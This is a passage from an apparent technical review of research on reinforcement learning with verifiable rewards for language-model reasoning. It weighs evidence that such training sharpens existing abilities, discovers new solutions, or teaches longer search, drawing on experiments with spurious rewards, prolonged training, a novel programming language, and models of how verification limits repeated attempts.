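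"Okay" works because of what Olmo had read. In mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data, the word opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample of this data and repeated the stage. Accuracy with a "Chicken" opening was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% when they used the unedited data. (On one problem, the model without the edit responded to "Chicken" by inventing a puzzle about chicken nuggets.)

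This is strong evidence that the ability was present before reinforcement learning, at least in these two models. It is weaker evidence about what ordinary text can teach, because Olmo's pretraining already included imitation of reasoning traces, which is close to distillation. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, and they didn't test models with several stages of post-training.

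RLVR can also make a model lose solutions at the first step. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. A program can list every valid solution, so they grouped the solutions by first number and operation, such as "4 ×", and checked which groups disappeared. They trained the Qwen2.5-3B base model with PPO. Between steps 50 and 275, its accuracy rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, but the share of all valid solutions that it found in 320 samples fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. That share had first risen from 9.7% before training, when it was low largely because the model seldom wrote a valid answer.

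Per token, probabilities changed 16 times as much before the first arithmetic operation as after it. For groups of solutions that the late model seldom started, writing the first few words for it, such as "Let me try: 4 ×", raised its success rate from 1.8% to 21.2%. The step-50 model reached 11.3% with the same kind of help, so training had made the model better at finishing these solutions even though it had almost stopped starting them.

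### Random changes to the weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, replaced training with random search. They made thousands of copies of a model, added small random changes to each copy's weights, and scored the copies on a small set of problems with known answers. The best 50 copies then voted on each test question. With the same training budget, this mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO on models with up to 8 billion parameters. It failed on models without pretraining and on very small ones. Gan and Isola concluded that the weights of a large pretrained model are surrounded by a "thicket" of other weight settings that specialize in different tasks, so even random search soon finds some.

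The comparison favors the method because it sets fifty attempts against one, and voting also helps models trained with GRPO. The method also uses information about correctness, since it picks the copies using known answers. Some of the improvement is superficial. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gained 19.0 points from putting answers in the required format and 12.3 from solving problems it had previously got wrong.

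Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains without changing the weights. They gave each copy of the model a fixed set of random preferences for some tokens over others, then selected and voted as before. This raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH500 from 63.3% to 81.3%. Random weight changes with the same number of candidates reached 74.7%, and ordinary sampling followed by a 50-way vote, with no selection, reached 77.7%.

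So the results can be explained without a thicket of specialists, although they don't rule one out. They still fit the sharpening explanation, because voting selects the answer the model reaches most often, and here that answer was usually right.

### Rewarding confidence

Training can exploit the same tendency. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) used GRPO but rewarded the model for confidence instead of correctness. They measured confidence by how strongly the model concentrated probability on a few possible next tokens, averaged over the trace. All their starting models had already been fine-tuned. To see whether the models were only learning to present answers properly, the researchers also trained versions with a reward for format alone.

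| Model | Test | Before | Format reward | Confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 11.0% | 15.6% | 27.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AMC | 22.1% | 26.5% | 33.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | 38.1% | 39.3% | 49.2% |

These gains go beyond format and aren't limited to Qwen models. However, on every benchmark except GSM8K, the models trained on the test questions, though without the answers. The AIME set also has only 30 questions. The Mistral result on GSM8K is the cleanest of the four. The other models gained a point or less on GSM8K.

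Confidence also carries some information, since a model tends to be more confident when it is correct, but rewarding confidence would also make a model surer of its confident mistakes. Setlur and Kumar note that self-rewarded training on a diverse mix of problems quickly became unstable and ended with much lower scores on the AIME and HMMT competitions than training with correct rewards did.

### Random and wrong rewards

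In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the link between reward and correctness entirely. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under several rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH500.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's most common answer in 64 samples | 27.1 points |
| A wrong answer that the model often gives | 24.1 points |
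| A coin flip | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

The gain from coin-flip rewards is the hardest to explain, because a random reward is as likely to favour a bad trace as a good one, so the updates should cancel out on average. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token at 1% gets no further push once it passes 1.2%. A token at 90% would have to pass 108%, which is impossible, so the limit never stops it from rising. Over many updates, this asymmetry favours what the model already tends to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation and finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is.

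Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, without running it. Shao and colleagues found code in 65% of its responses before training and in over 90% afterwards, even with spurious rewards. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. If those accuracy rates had stayed fixed, a rise from 65% to 90% would have added only about 8 points, well short of the 21.4-point gain, so either the code improved or something else changed too.

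The same rewards nearly always failed on Llama and OLMo2 models, so Shao and colleagues warned against drawing conclusions about RLVR from Qwen alone. But the model family may not be the deciding factor. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards also helped a Llama model on two of the tasks tested, which suggests they work where a model is already well suited to the task.

### Had the models seen the answers?

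Another explanation is that Qwen's pretraining data may have included the MATH500 problems, and any disturbance to the model helps it recall the answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this with evidence from the models' internals. Training with spurious rewards seemed to activate memorised answers in Qwen but not in Llama or OLMo-2. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), random rewards improved Qwen's results on MATH500, but only correct rewards helped reliably on newly generated calculations. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) also tested new arithmetic problems and found that random rewards did not improve performance and often made it worse.

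Shao and colleagues' own results on harder tests are consistent with this. On AIME 2024, random and wrong-answer rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, whose problems are too recent for any of the models to have seen, the weak and spurious rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

But memorisation can't account for all of these gains. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used random rewards with OLMo-2 and got gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. In one experiment, they replaced the training questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a maths problem. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never exceeded 23%.

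They also trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of ordinary pretraining and one from early in mid-training, on the same traces with the same random rewards. When the traces came from the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average over 16 runs, and the later one gained 13.7. The difference must therefore come from what each checkpoint had already learned.

Their most striking scores, though, are the best of many runs. With traces from the earlier checkpoint, one run raised the later checkpoint's score from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. Identifying that run requires the correct answers, much as Gan and Isola needed them to choose among random weight changes.

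### One example, and the problem of format

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by RLVR on a single problem, with correct rewards. The model's MATH500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,200 problems. One problem can't teach a model much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability it needed.

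Most of that 37.6-point gain came from correcting format, and only 8.6 points remained after the researchers accounted for this. The base model repeated itself in up to about 40% of its MATH500 responses, and a response that doesn't end cleanly can be marked wrong even when the model has solved the problem. For the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, including the example in the prompt raised accuracy from 51.0% to 75.4% without any training, although training on the example did better.

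This model is so sensitive to prompts that even an irrelevant one can help. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a prompt unrelated to the task added 19.4 points on MATH500 over the default prompt, nearly as much as random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that many papers measured their base models badly and so exaggerated the effect of training. They think RLVR should at least beat a base model given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

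These objections weaken the claim that random rewards improve reasoning, but they don't all weaken the case for sharpening. If a model could already solve the problems but presented its answers badly, training still added little to its mathematical ability. But if it had memorised the answers, we can't tell whether it could work them out.

### What equal accuracy shows

If a fixed opening adds 36 points on MATH500, a similar gain from RLVR isn't evidence that RLVR taught the model anything new. The two gains could still arise in different ways, since two methods could each raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 75% by fixing its mistakes on entirely different problems.

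In Karan and Du's tests of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, power sampling and GRPO had similar accuracy on one attempt but produced different distributions of solutions. As k grew, GRPO's pass@k levelled off, while power sampling's kept improving until it met the base model's curve. GRPO's traces were also concentrated among those to which the base model assigned the highest likelihood, while power sampling's were more spread out.

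Combining two interventions is a better test of mechanism, because their gains should add up if they work independently. Wang and colleagues ran GRPO with the useful opening already fixed. Before any training, the opening alone gave about the same gain as 100 steps of ordinary GRPO for Olmo and 50 for Qwen3-14B, and the training then added little. Together with the changes in token probabilities, this is good evidence that RLVR worked mostly through the opening in those runs. In Zhou and Li's puzzle, by contrast, training also nearly doubled the model's success after a supplied opening, so the choice of opening was only part of the effect.

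Most of these comparisons measure single-attempt accuracy on tests such as MATH500. They provide much less evidence about the problems that matter for discovery, which are those a base model still fails after hundreds of attempts.

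## The case for discovery

Advocates of discovery accept much of the evidence for sharpening, but they think it comes from training runs that were too short, on problems that were too similar, to show anything else. In Yue and colleagues' comparison of algorithms, for instance, the model made only about 77 attempts at each problem. With more practice, a model could apply what it learns on other problems, and its common mistakes could become rarer, leaving more probability for other traces. Together, these changes could eventually lead it to a correct trace that training can reinforce.

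Researchers at NVIDIA have argued for this view at length. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) says that the perceived limits of RLVR "are sometimes artifacts of algorithmic design", such as drawing too few samples per problem.

### Longer training on more varied problems

NVIDIA's main evidence is ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. NVIDIA started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and trained it on about 136,000 problems: 40,000 in mathematics, 37,000 logic puzzles from Reasoning Gym, 25,000 in science, 24,000 in programming and 10,000 in following instructions. Answers in mathematics and science earned a reward of 0 or 1. Answers to the other tasks could earn partial credit, such as the fraction of tests that a program passed. Training took eight successive runs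 and about 16,000 GPU-hours.

Long training runs tend to fail because the model's outputs become too uniform, which leaves GRPO with no differences between traces to learn from. The team sampled at a high temperature of 1.2, let updates raise the probability of unlikely tokens further than usual, and kept a small penalty for moving away from a reference model. When validation scores fell or stopped rising, they replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained and continued training.

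In principle, such a reset could let a model move far from where it started while staying close to its current reference. Under the formula for ideal training with β = 0.2, each round multiplies the odds of a correct trace by about 148. The first round would raise a solution's probability from one in a million to only about 0.015%. If the trained model becomes the new reference after each round, a second round would raise the probability to about 2%, and a third to about 77%.

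ProRL's penalty was much weaker, with β = 0.0001, so the ideal policy would have been almost free to move even without resets. In practice, resets helped by getting training moving again. *Scaling Up RL* reports that the penalty could come to dominate the training objective and slow learning, and that programming scores dropped sharply when the first run continued unchanged.

The trained model improved by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Some of the gain on logic puzzles, which looks like the best evidence for discovery, came from formatting. The puzzle instructions required answers inside particular tags, but the starting model kept putting them in a box, so it scored badly even on simple arithmetic. The trained model often made no meaningful progress on the harder puzzle categories, including games and abstract pattern puzzles.

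The gains from longer training also shrank. After 3,000 steps, the second version of ProRL scored 61.7 on mathematics, and another 535 steps raised the score only to 62.0. Liu and colleagues then increased the number of samples per problem from 16 to 512. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, a group of 16 contains a correct trace 1.6% of the time, and a group of 512 contains one 40% of the time. After 191 steps with the larger groups, the mathematics score reached 63.0.

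They also give a theoretical reason to expect less shrinkage with large groups. In a simplified model with a single choice of token, three contributions determine how one update changes the total probability of correct tokens. Raising the probability of sampled correct tokens increases the total, as does lowering the probability of sampled incorrect ones. The third contribution comes from unsampled tokens and can reduce the total. A token with probability p adds p²(1 − p)^N to this third contribution on average, where N is the number of samples. For a token at 1%, the factor (1 − p)^N falls from 0.85 with 16 samples to 0.006 with 512, so the harmful part nearly vanishes.

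This argument concerns the total probability of correct tokens, and a rare correct token that goes unsampled can still lose probability. The theory therefore better explains how training might avoid losing solutions than how it finds them. The measured advantage is also small. At equal training time, the larger groups raised single-attempt accuracy by a third of a percentage point across more than 10,000 test problems. That gain is evidence that the plateau wasn't final, but single-attempt accuracy doesn't measure coverage.

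### Had the starting model really failed?

The discovery claim for ProRL depends on puzzles that its starting model seemed unable to solve. Wu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on ProRL, repeated the tests with clearer instructions about format and accepted answers written in more ways, such as fractions in mathematical typesetting or digits without spaces. The starting model then had some success on all 15 tasks they report. With the largest number of samples, ProRL and the starting model both solved every problem on nine tasks, and each led on three of the other six.

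| Task (starting model / ProRL) | 1 sample | 256 samples | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0% / 18% | 36% / 100% | 100% / 100% (8,192 samples) |
| Colouring a graph with 20 vertices | 0% / 88% | 29% / 100% | 90% / 100% (4,096 samples) |
| Transforming rows of digits | 1% / 4% | 40% / 57% | 57% / 68% (2,048 samples) |
| Counting legs | 4% / 28% | 32% / 30% | 40% / 30% (1,024 samples) |

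So complete failure was partly due to the strict answer checker. The second row is still impressive, because ProRL solved every graph problem within eight attempts, while the starting model needed thousands to solve nine in ten. A few of the starting model's successes may also have been lucky guesses. If the starting model is allowed 256 attempts per problem, ProRL's improvement counts as discovery on most of the graphs, but with 4,096 attempts, nearly all of it counts as sharpening.

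NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* reports sustained improvement in pass@k for ProRL's second version. On a wider range of tests, Wu and colleagues found that this version solved 48 problems that the starting model had missed at the same budget, 39 of them outside mathematics, but missed 175 that the starting model had solved. ProRL therefore supports the claim that long training on varied tasks can bring some problems into practical reach, but not that coverage grows overall.

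### A programming language that no model had seen

A cleaner test needs problems that couldn't have been in the model's pretraining data. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built such a test, DELTA, from families of programming problems generated from templates. The most unusual families are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player sorts robots that carry strips of coloured tape. The researchers invented a small programming language for it, with two main kinds of instruction. One removes the first colour from a robot's tape and routes the robot according to that colour. The other adds a colour to the end of the tape.

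In the family they studied most closely, called HAS, a program must accept every robot whose tape contains a given sequence, such as green-green-red-blue-blue. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had already been fine-tuned. It solved none of the 100 test problems with 128 attempts at each. At 95% confidence, 128 failures on a single problem only rule out a success rate above 2.3%, but the 12,800 failures across all the problems put the average success rate below about one in 4,300.

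GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward did not improve this model. If eight programs pass between two and six of their ten tests, they all score 0 and the group produces no training signal. So Sun and colleagues first rewarded the fraction of tests passed, which lets the algorithm prefer a program that passes six tests to one that passes two. This reward stopped helping after about 100 steps, when fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test. They then switched to the pass-or-fail reward and continued training.

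For about 450 more steps, the success rate stayed below 1%. Then it rose sharply, and the final model solved all the test problems. The researchers call this "grokking", which is when a network seems to have stopped learning and then suddenly generalises.

Rare successes could explain the long wait. Each step used 48 problems with 16 attempts each, so 450 steps produced about 346,000 attempts. Even at a success rate of one in 10,000, about 35 of them would have been correct, and each success could help with the other problems because they all belonged to one family. When the researchers saved successful traces and put them back into later groups, the jump came earlier, which supports this explanation.

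A sudden jump in accuracy can also come from steady amplification of a solution that the model already produced, but very rarely. Suppose the odds of success grow tenfold every 100 steps. Accuracy then rises from 0.001% to 1% in the first 300 steps, which looks flat on a chart, and from 1% to 91% in the next 300.

Even so, during the run the model went from no success in thousands of attempts to near-certain success, as discovery predicts. This result also supports the complaint about short runs, because the model made about 470 attempts at each training problem before its success rate jumped, six times as many as in Yue and colleagues' comparison of algorithms. Sun and colleagues add that ordinary benchmarks can hide such changes, because they average a few very hard problems with many easier ones. In chess, too, Shen and colleagues found that on hard puzzles reinforcement learning brought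 out correct moves that had been nearly absent, though it also reinforced wrong ones.

The method didn't always work. On a harder Manufactoria family called PREPEND, the fraction of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and no program ever passed them all. In a separate experiment, the model learned to write simulations of bouncing balls and scored 70–85% on new problems like those in training, but only in the single digits on the hardest versions. Its score stayed near zero on problems that called for a different kind of solution, such as finding a perfectly repeating path.

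### Does partial credit count as outside help?

A defender of sharpening could object that DELTA's starting model didn't discover anything from pass-or-fail rewards. It failed under the standard method and succeeded only after researchers gave it more information. When pass-or-fail training began after the warm-up, the model already produced a correct program now and then. That training could therefore be sharpening, with any discovery confined to the warm-up.

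That description of the two stages is fair, but the model wasn't imitating someone else's solution. The partial reward came from the same tests as the strict one and showed the model no correct program. It gave more credit to failed programs that were closer to working. Unlike in distillation, or in methods that show the model part of a teacher's solution, the model had to write every successful program itself. The failure on PREPEND is also evidence that partial credit doesn't give the answer away.

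Training on easier problems first is more doubtful evidence of discovery. Sun and colleagues tried replacing the partial reward with a sequence of simpler problem families. Two versions of the model trained on the same basic problems, then on different families of about equal difficulty. One practised recognising colour patterns, and the other practised treating colours as binary digits and comparing the numbers. The first version mastered HAS, while the second got stuck at a low success rate. HAS mostly requires pattern recognition, so whoever chose that family gave the model a useful hint about which skill to learn first.

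It is also debatable whether the final program was new. The language was new, but the program reads symbols one by one and tracks how much of a pattern it has matched, which is a standard technique in computer science. The model may have already known the technique and learned to express it in unfamiliar instructions. DELTA therefore gives good evidence that reinforcement learning can find solutions that were out of practical reach, but weaker evidence that it can find ideas that pretraining hadn't supplied.

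### Discovery first, sharpening later

Experiments on small models can't rule out that discovery depends on scale. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model with a trillion parameters, about 63 billion of which are active for any one token. As with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, they used no human-written examples of reasoning between pretraining and reinforcement learning. They raised the limit on trace length in stages from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. The model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, while a version with 104 billion parameters scored only 71.7% after 5,200 steps.

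Tang and colleagues also tracked pass@1024 during early training. It rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They conclude that training has two phases. In the first, the model discovers dormant reasoning patterns, which let it solve new problems. In the second, it becomes more reliable on problems it can already solve.

The same paper calls pretrained knowledge "a rigid upper bound" and holds that reinforcement learning can't invent a mathematical concept or proof technique that was missing from the pretraining data. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of discovery. It fits a weaker version, in which the model already has the necessary knowledge but rarely uses it, even in a thousand attempts. The experiment doesn't establish either claim. A rise in pass@1024 shows that more problems became solvable within 1,024 attempts, but not that the model already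 had the knowledge to solve them. Testing the upper bound would require removing a technique from the pretraining data and checking whether reinforcement learning could recover it. The larger model's advantage is consistent with such a bound, but it could also mean that larger models learn faster from the same rewards.

The early rise could also come from the model learning the answer format. Tang and colleagues gave one point for a correct answer and another for the required format, so the model could learn the format even from problems it never solved. Suppose a base model finds the right answer to a problem in 10% of its traces but puts only 1% of its answers in the required format. Then one trace in a thousand passes, and pass@1024 is 64%. Once the model has learned the format, pass@1024 is almost 100%, even if its mathematics has not improved.

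Formatting doesn't have to be that bad to matter on the hardest problems. If one trace in a thousand reaches the right answer, but half of those answers are marked wrong because of their format, pass@1024 is 40%. Fixing the format raises it to 64%. The early rise in Zhou and Li's Countdown experiment had a similar cause. Scoring Ring-Zero's base model with more lenient answer extraction, as Wu and colleagues did for ProRL, would show how much of Ring-Zero's early rise came from better formatting.

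*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked inside smaller models and found that short training mostly taught formatting, while longer training added a modest improvement in reasoning. It also retested a base model on 29 grade-school problems that its trained version had solved but the base model had failed when always choosing the likeliest token. When sampled, the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Gains like these on easy problems can't be counted as discovery, even if longer training does improve reasoning.

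### New mathematics

AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, so their output can be new to the world. But a new proof doesn't show that the base model was practically unable to write it. The systems that find such proofs may succeed because of pretraining, reinforcement learning, or a search that makes a huge number of attempts and keeps the few that pass a check. Search alone can be enough, since a model with a one-in-ten-million chance of writing a particular proof would be expected to write it ten times in a hundred million attempts. To credit reinforcement learning, a laboratory would have to show that the base model fails where the trained model succeeds when both use the same search system and the same amount of computation.

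## The case for chaining

A model can also search within a single trace, and according to the chaining explanation, RLVR teaches it to keep searching. Setlur and colleagues developed this explanation in *e3* ("exploration enables extrapolation"). They argue that longer searches emerge when a model checks answers better than it produces them, learns from both its failures and its successes, and has enough room to keep writing.

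### How failures lead to longer searches

Chaining starts with a verification-generation gap, which means that checking an answer is easier than finding one. In Countdown, a player might have to make 24 from 2, 3, 5 and 9. Finding a combination takes some searching, but confirming that (9 − 5) × 2 × 3 = 24 takes only three steps. A model that checks reliably can work by guessing, because it can reject a bad guess and make another. Even before reinforcement learning, Setlur and colleagues' Countdown model succeeded more often in traces with more rounds of attempting and checking.

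In many wrong traces, the model reaches a wrong answer and stops without trying again. GRPO then makes every token in that trace less likely, including the one that ends the text. The lost probability goes to other tokens. Suppose that after a certain wrong answer the model stops 90% of the time, writes "Wait" 8% of the time and writes something else 2% of the time. If training cuts stopping to 80% and the other options keep their proportions, the probability of "Wait" doubles to 16%. The model then makes more second attempts. Some of them succeed, and training rewards those longer traces directly.

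When training penalizes a response, most of the probability it loses goes to responses that were already likely. The sharpening account says this narrows the model's output, but it can also help the model reason. If the most likely alternative to stopping is to keep working, then penalizing the model for stopping after a wrong answer makes it keep working more often. Rejection fine-tuning doesn't have this effect because it never directly discourages the model from stopping after a wrong answer.

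A group of traces that all fail produces no training signal, so a model has to learn the habit of retrying by training on problems it sometimes solves, and then apply that habit to problems it never solves.

### What another attempt is worth

Setlur and colleagues formalise the idea in what they call the p^k model. A language model makes up to k attempts at a problem, each of which fails with probability p, and it checks every attempt perfectly. If the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability p^k. With p = 0.8 and ten attempts, that is about 11%, so the language model succeeds 89% of the time. Training can raise the success rate by lowering p or by raising k, as chaining does.

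Real models make mistakes when they check, and a small extension of the formula shows how much this matters. Let c be the probability that an attempt is right and f the probability that the model accepts a wrong answer, and assume that it always accepts a right one. It tries again only if the last attempt was wrong and it noticed, which happens with probability q = (1 − c)(1 − f). It succeeds on the first attempt with probability c, on the second with probability qc, on the third with probability q²c, and so on. Over k attempts this adds up to

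c(1 − q^k) / (1 − q)

For attempts that are right 20% of the time (c = 0.2), the formula gives:

| Wrong answers accepted (f) | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 49% | 89% | 100% |
| 5% | 20% | 47% | 78% | 83% |
| 25% | 20% | 39% | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

With no limit on attempts, the odds of success equal the odds for a single attempt divided by f, the fraction of wrong answers the model accepts. A model with a 20% chance of being right on each attempt has odds of 1 to 4. If it accepts a quarter of its wrong answers, its odds rise to 1 to 1, so it can't do better than 50%, however long it searches. Over a long search, halving f helps as much as doubling the odds that each guess is right.

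The formula also predicts when a model should benefit from room for more attempts than it had in training. With perfect checking, going from ten attempts to twenty raises success from 89% to 99%, but if f is 25%, the extra attempts add almost nothing.

In *Learning to Correct*, Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2026) study a related case in which the model receives an outside checker's verdict, right or wrong, after each attempt, so it can't accept a wrong answer. They show that weighting each attempt only by whether that attempt passed biases the training updates, and derive weights that remove the bias.

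Setlur and colleagues also simulated the p^k model with a tiny program that repeatedly picks one of 100 actions or stops. Only one action is correct, and at the start the program is very unlikely to pick it. Under GRPO, the average run grew from 15 actions to 45 as stopping became rarer. Once runs were long enough to occasionally include the correct action, its probability rose sharply and runs became shorter again. The simulated training therefore moved from exploration to sharpening. Without the negative gradient, neither reward nor length increased. Language models in the same project didn't later produce shorter responses, perhaps because direct routes to the answer are much harder to find in real problems.

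### Does the model have to be good at checking?

To test this, Setlur and colleagues compared Countdown with multiplying two five-digit numbers, using versions of Llama-3.2-3B. Checking a product is about as hard as computing it, since the model has to multiply again or divide, and the first multiplication model seldom tried. The researchers then fine-tuned a second multiplication model on correct traces from stronger models, which checked smaller steps along the way.

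In Countdown, raising the training limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens produced longer traces and higher accuracy. The plain multiplication model stopped benefiting at 2,048 tokens, and its traces stayed far below the higher limit. The version that had learned to check wrote longer traces as training went on. With 16 times as many tokens as in training, the plain multiplication model gained at most two points, while Countdown models trained with 512 or 1,024 tokens kept improving at 8 to 16 times those limits.

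The formula predicts this pattern, but the multiplication comparison has possible confounds, because distillation may have improved the model's arithmetic or taught it to write at length. The Countdown model wasn't a purely pretrained model either, because Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) had already fine-tuned it for their own experiments with the game in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*.

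Removing the negative gradient, meaning the updates from failed traces, gives better evidence. Setlur and colleagues ran GRPO with and without these updates. In Countdown, removing them stopped the growth in attempts and length, lowered accuracy and made the model's choice of next token much less varied. For the plain multiplication model, removing them made little difference to accuracy or the number of checks. For the multiplication model that had learned to check, both were much higher with the updates than without them. Distillation can't explain this difference, because both runs started from the same distilled model.

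*QwenLong-L1.5* (2025), a project on reasoning over long documents, gives some independent support. It reports that deleting some of the negative gradient can stabilise training, but deleting too much reduces exploration and eventually hurts results.

With training, the Countdown model became less likely to repeat the attempt it had just made, and its later attempts depended more on the earlier ones, so it was doing more than guessing repeatedly. For a fixed total number of attempts, putting more of them into each trace worked better than spreading them over more traces, and this advantage grew during training.

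Countdown models trained with room for longer outputs also stayed closer to the starting model, token by token. This further weakens Yue and colleagues' argument from perplexity, because a long search made of familiar steps would have low perplexity under the base model even if that model would almost never complete one.

### Matching difficulty to length

The negative gradient can also discourage searching. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, a trace that would have found the answer after 5,000 counts as a failure, so training makes long searches less likely. Setlur and colleagues trained three models on easy mathematics problems, with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The model trained at 4,000 did best of the three when tested at 4,000, but its accuracy didn't improve between 8,000 and 32,000. The 16,000 limit made the updates too noisy, and the resulting model did worse when tested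 at 16,000 than the one trained at 8,000.

A tight token limit does more harm when training on hard problems, because they need longer traces. With a training limit of 8,000 tokens, training on easy problems alone led to better AIME 2025 results at 32,000 tokens than training on a mixture of difficulties, even though AIME problems resemble the hard ones. On a matching test at the training length, the mixture scored higher, 58.9% against 54.3%. A developer who tests only at the training length would therefore choose the model that makes less use of extra tokens.

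*e3* raises difficulty and length together. At each stage, it uses the smallest limit B that satisfies

accuracy with 2B tokens ≤ 1.2 × accuracy with B tokens

so that doubling the room would improve the current model by no more than a fifth. If doubling would help more than that, too many promising traces are being cut off. For mathematics, this rule led to 8,000 tokens on easy problems, and the researchers then used 16,000 on medium and hard ones. In Countdown, raising both together worked better than raising either one alone.

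### Results on competition problems

Setlur and colleagues applied the full method to Qwen3-1.7B and tested it on two 2025 competitions:

| Samples per problem (k) | AIME before | AIME after | HMMT before | HMMT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.5% | 43.8% | 22.2% | 24.7% |
| 4 | 47.0% | 56.7% | 33.0% | 37.0% |
| 8 | 52.4% | 60.8% | 39.5% | 44.1% |
| 16 | 58.3% | 64.0% | 46.7% | 50.8% |
| 32 | 65.2% | 67.2% | 54.9% | 56.1% |

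They conclude that the method does more than sharpen, since pass@k rises at every k measured. But the gain on AIME shrinks from 8.3 points with one sample to 2.0 points with 32. The test has only 30 problems, so two points is 0.6 of a problem, which is practically a tie. The measurements end at k = 32, and the curves could still cross with more samples, as they did in Yue and colleagues' tests. Sharpening alone could also explain the gain in single-attempt accuracy. A model that always solved whatever Qwen3-1.7B solves within 32 tries would score about 65% on one attempt, well above the trained model's 43.8%.

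On the same AIME test, ProRL raised its starting model's pass@32 from 52.5% to 58.0%, a larger gain than *e3*'s, though its starting model was weaker. But on Wu and colleagues' wider set of tests, ProRL lost more problems than it gained, so a small rise on one competition is weak evidence that coverage has grown in general.

Setlur and colleagues call Qwen3-1.7B their base model, but Qwen had already post-trained that model to reason. The version with only pretraining is called Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The experiment therefore tests whether more reinforcement learning can improve a model that already reasons at length, and provides little evidence about how such reasoning first develops.

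The model trained with at most 16,000 tokens, but its accuracy on both competitions kept rising up to 32,000, where most other open models had levelled off. It also did better than a method that forces a model to continue by adding "Wait" when it would otherwise stop, so the benefit doesn't come from extra text alone. Some of it may come from traces that were nearly finished at 16,000 tokens and only needed room for the answer. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this ability. Among the existing models that Setlur and colleagues tested, those trained by reinforcement learning used extra tokens little better than a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

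### Longer traces without better searches

Longer traces are evidence of chaining only if the extra text helps the model reach the answer. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the growth in length to the way GRPO averages its updates, which in the standard version divides each trace's contribution by its number of tokens. Suppose two wrong traces have the same advantage, −0.58, but one has 1,000 tokens and the other 4,000. Each token gets a weight of −0.00058 in the short trace and −0.000145 in the long one. Because the penalty per token is a quarter as large in the long trace, training favours long failures over short ones. Among correct traces, the same division favours short ones.

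Dr. GRPO also removes this division. In tests on the pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B, traces grew along with the reward under both algorithms. Under GRPO, they kept growing after the reward's growth had slowed, while Dr. GRPO largely prevented this and produced much shorter wrong answers at similar accuracy. So the bias accounts for some of the growth but not all. *R²PO* (2026) found a milder version of the pattern on 100 grade-school problems. As GRPO training continued, wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while correct ones stayed at 212.

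This bias can't explain the language-model results in *e3*, because Setlur and colleagues used a version of GRPO that weights all tokens equally. (Their simulation did average over each run, so the bias may have contributed to the growth there.) But equal weighting gives a long successful trace more total influence than a short one. In tests on a model with 104 billion parameters, Tang and colleagues found that traces grew under equal weighting and stayed the same length when they divided by the number of tokens, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues' argument suggests. The direction of the effect may depend on whether a model's long traces are mostly successes or mostly failures.

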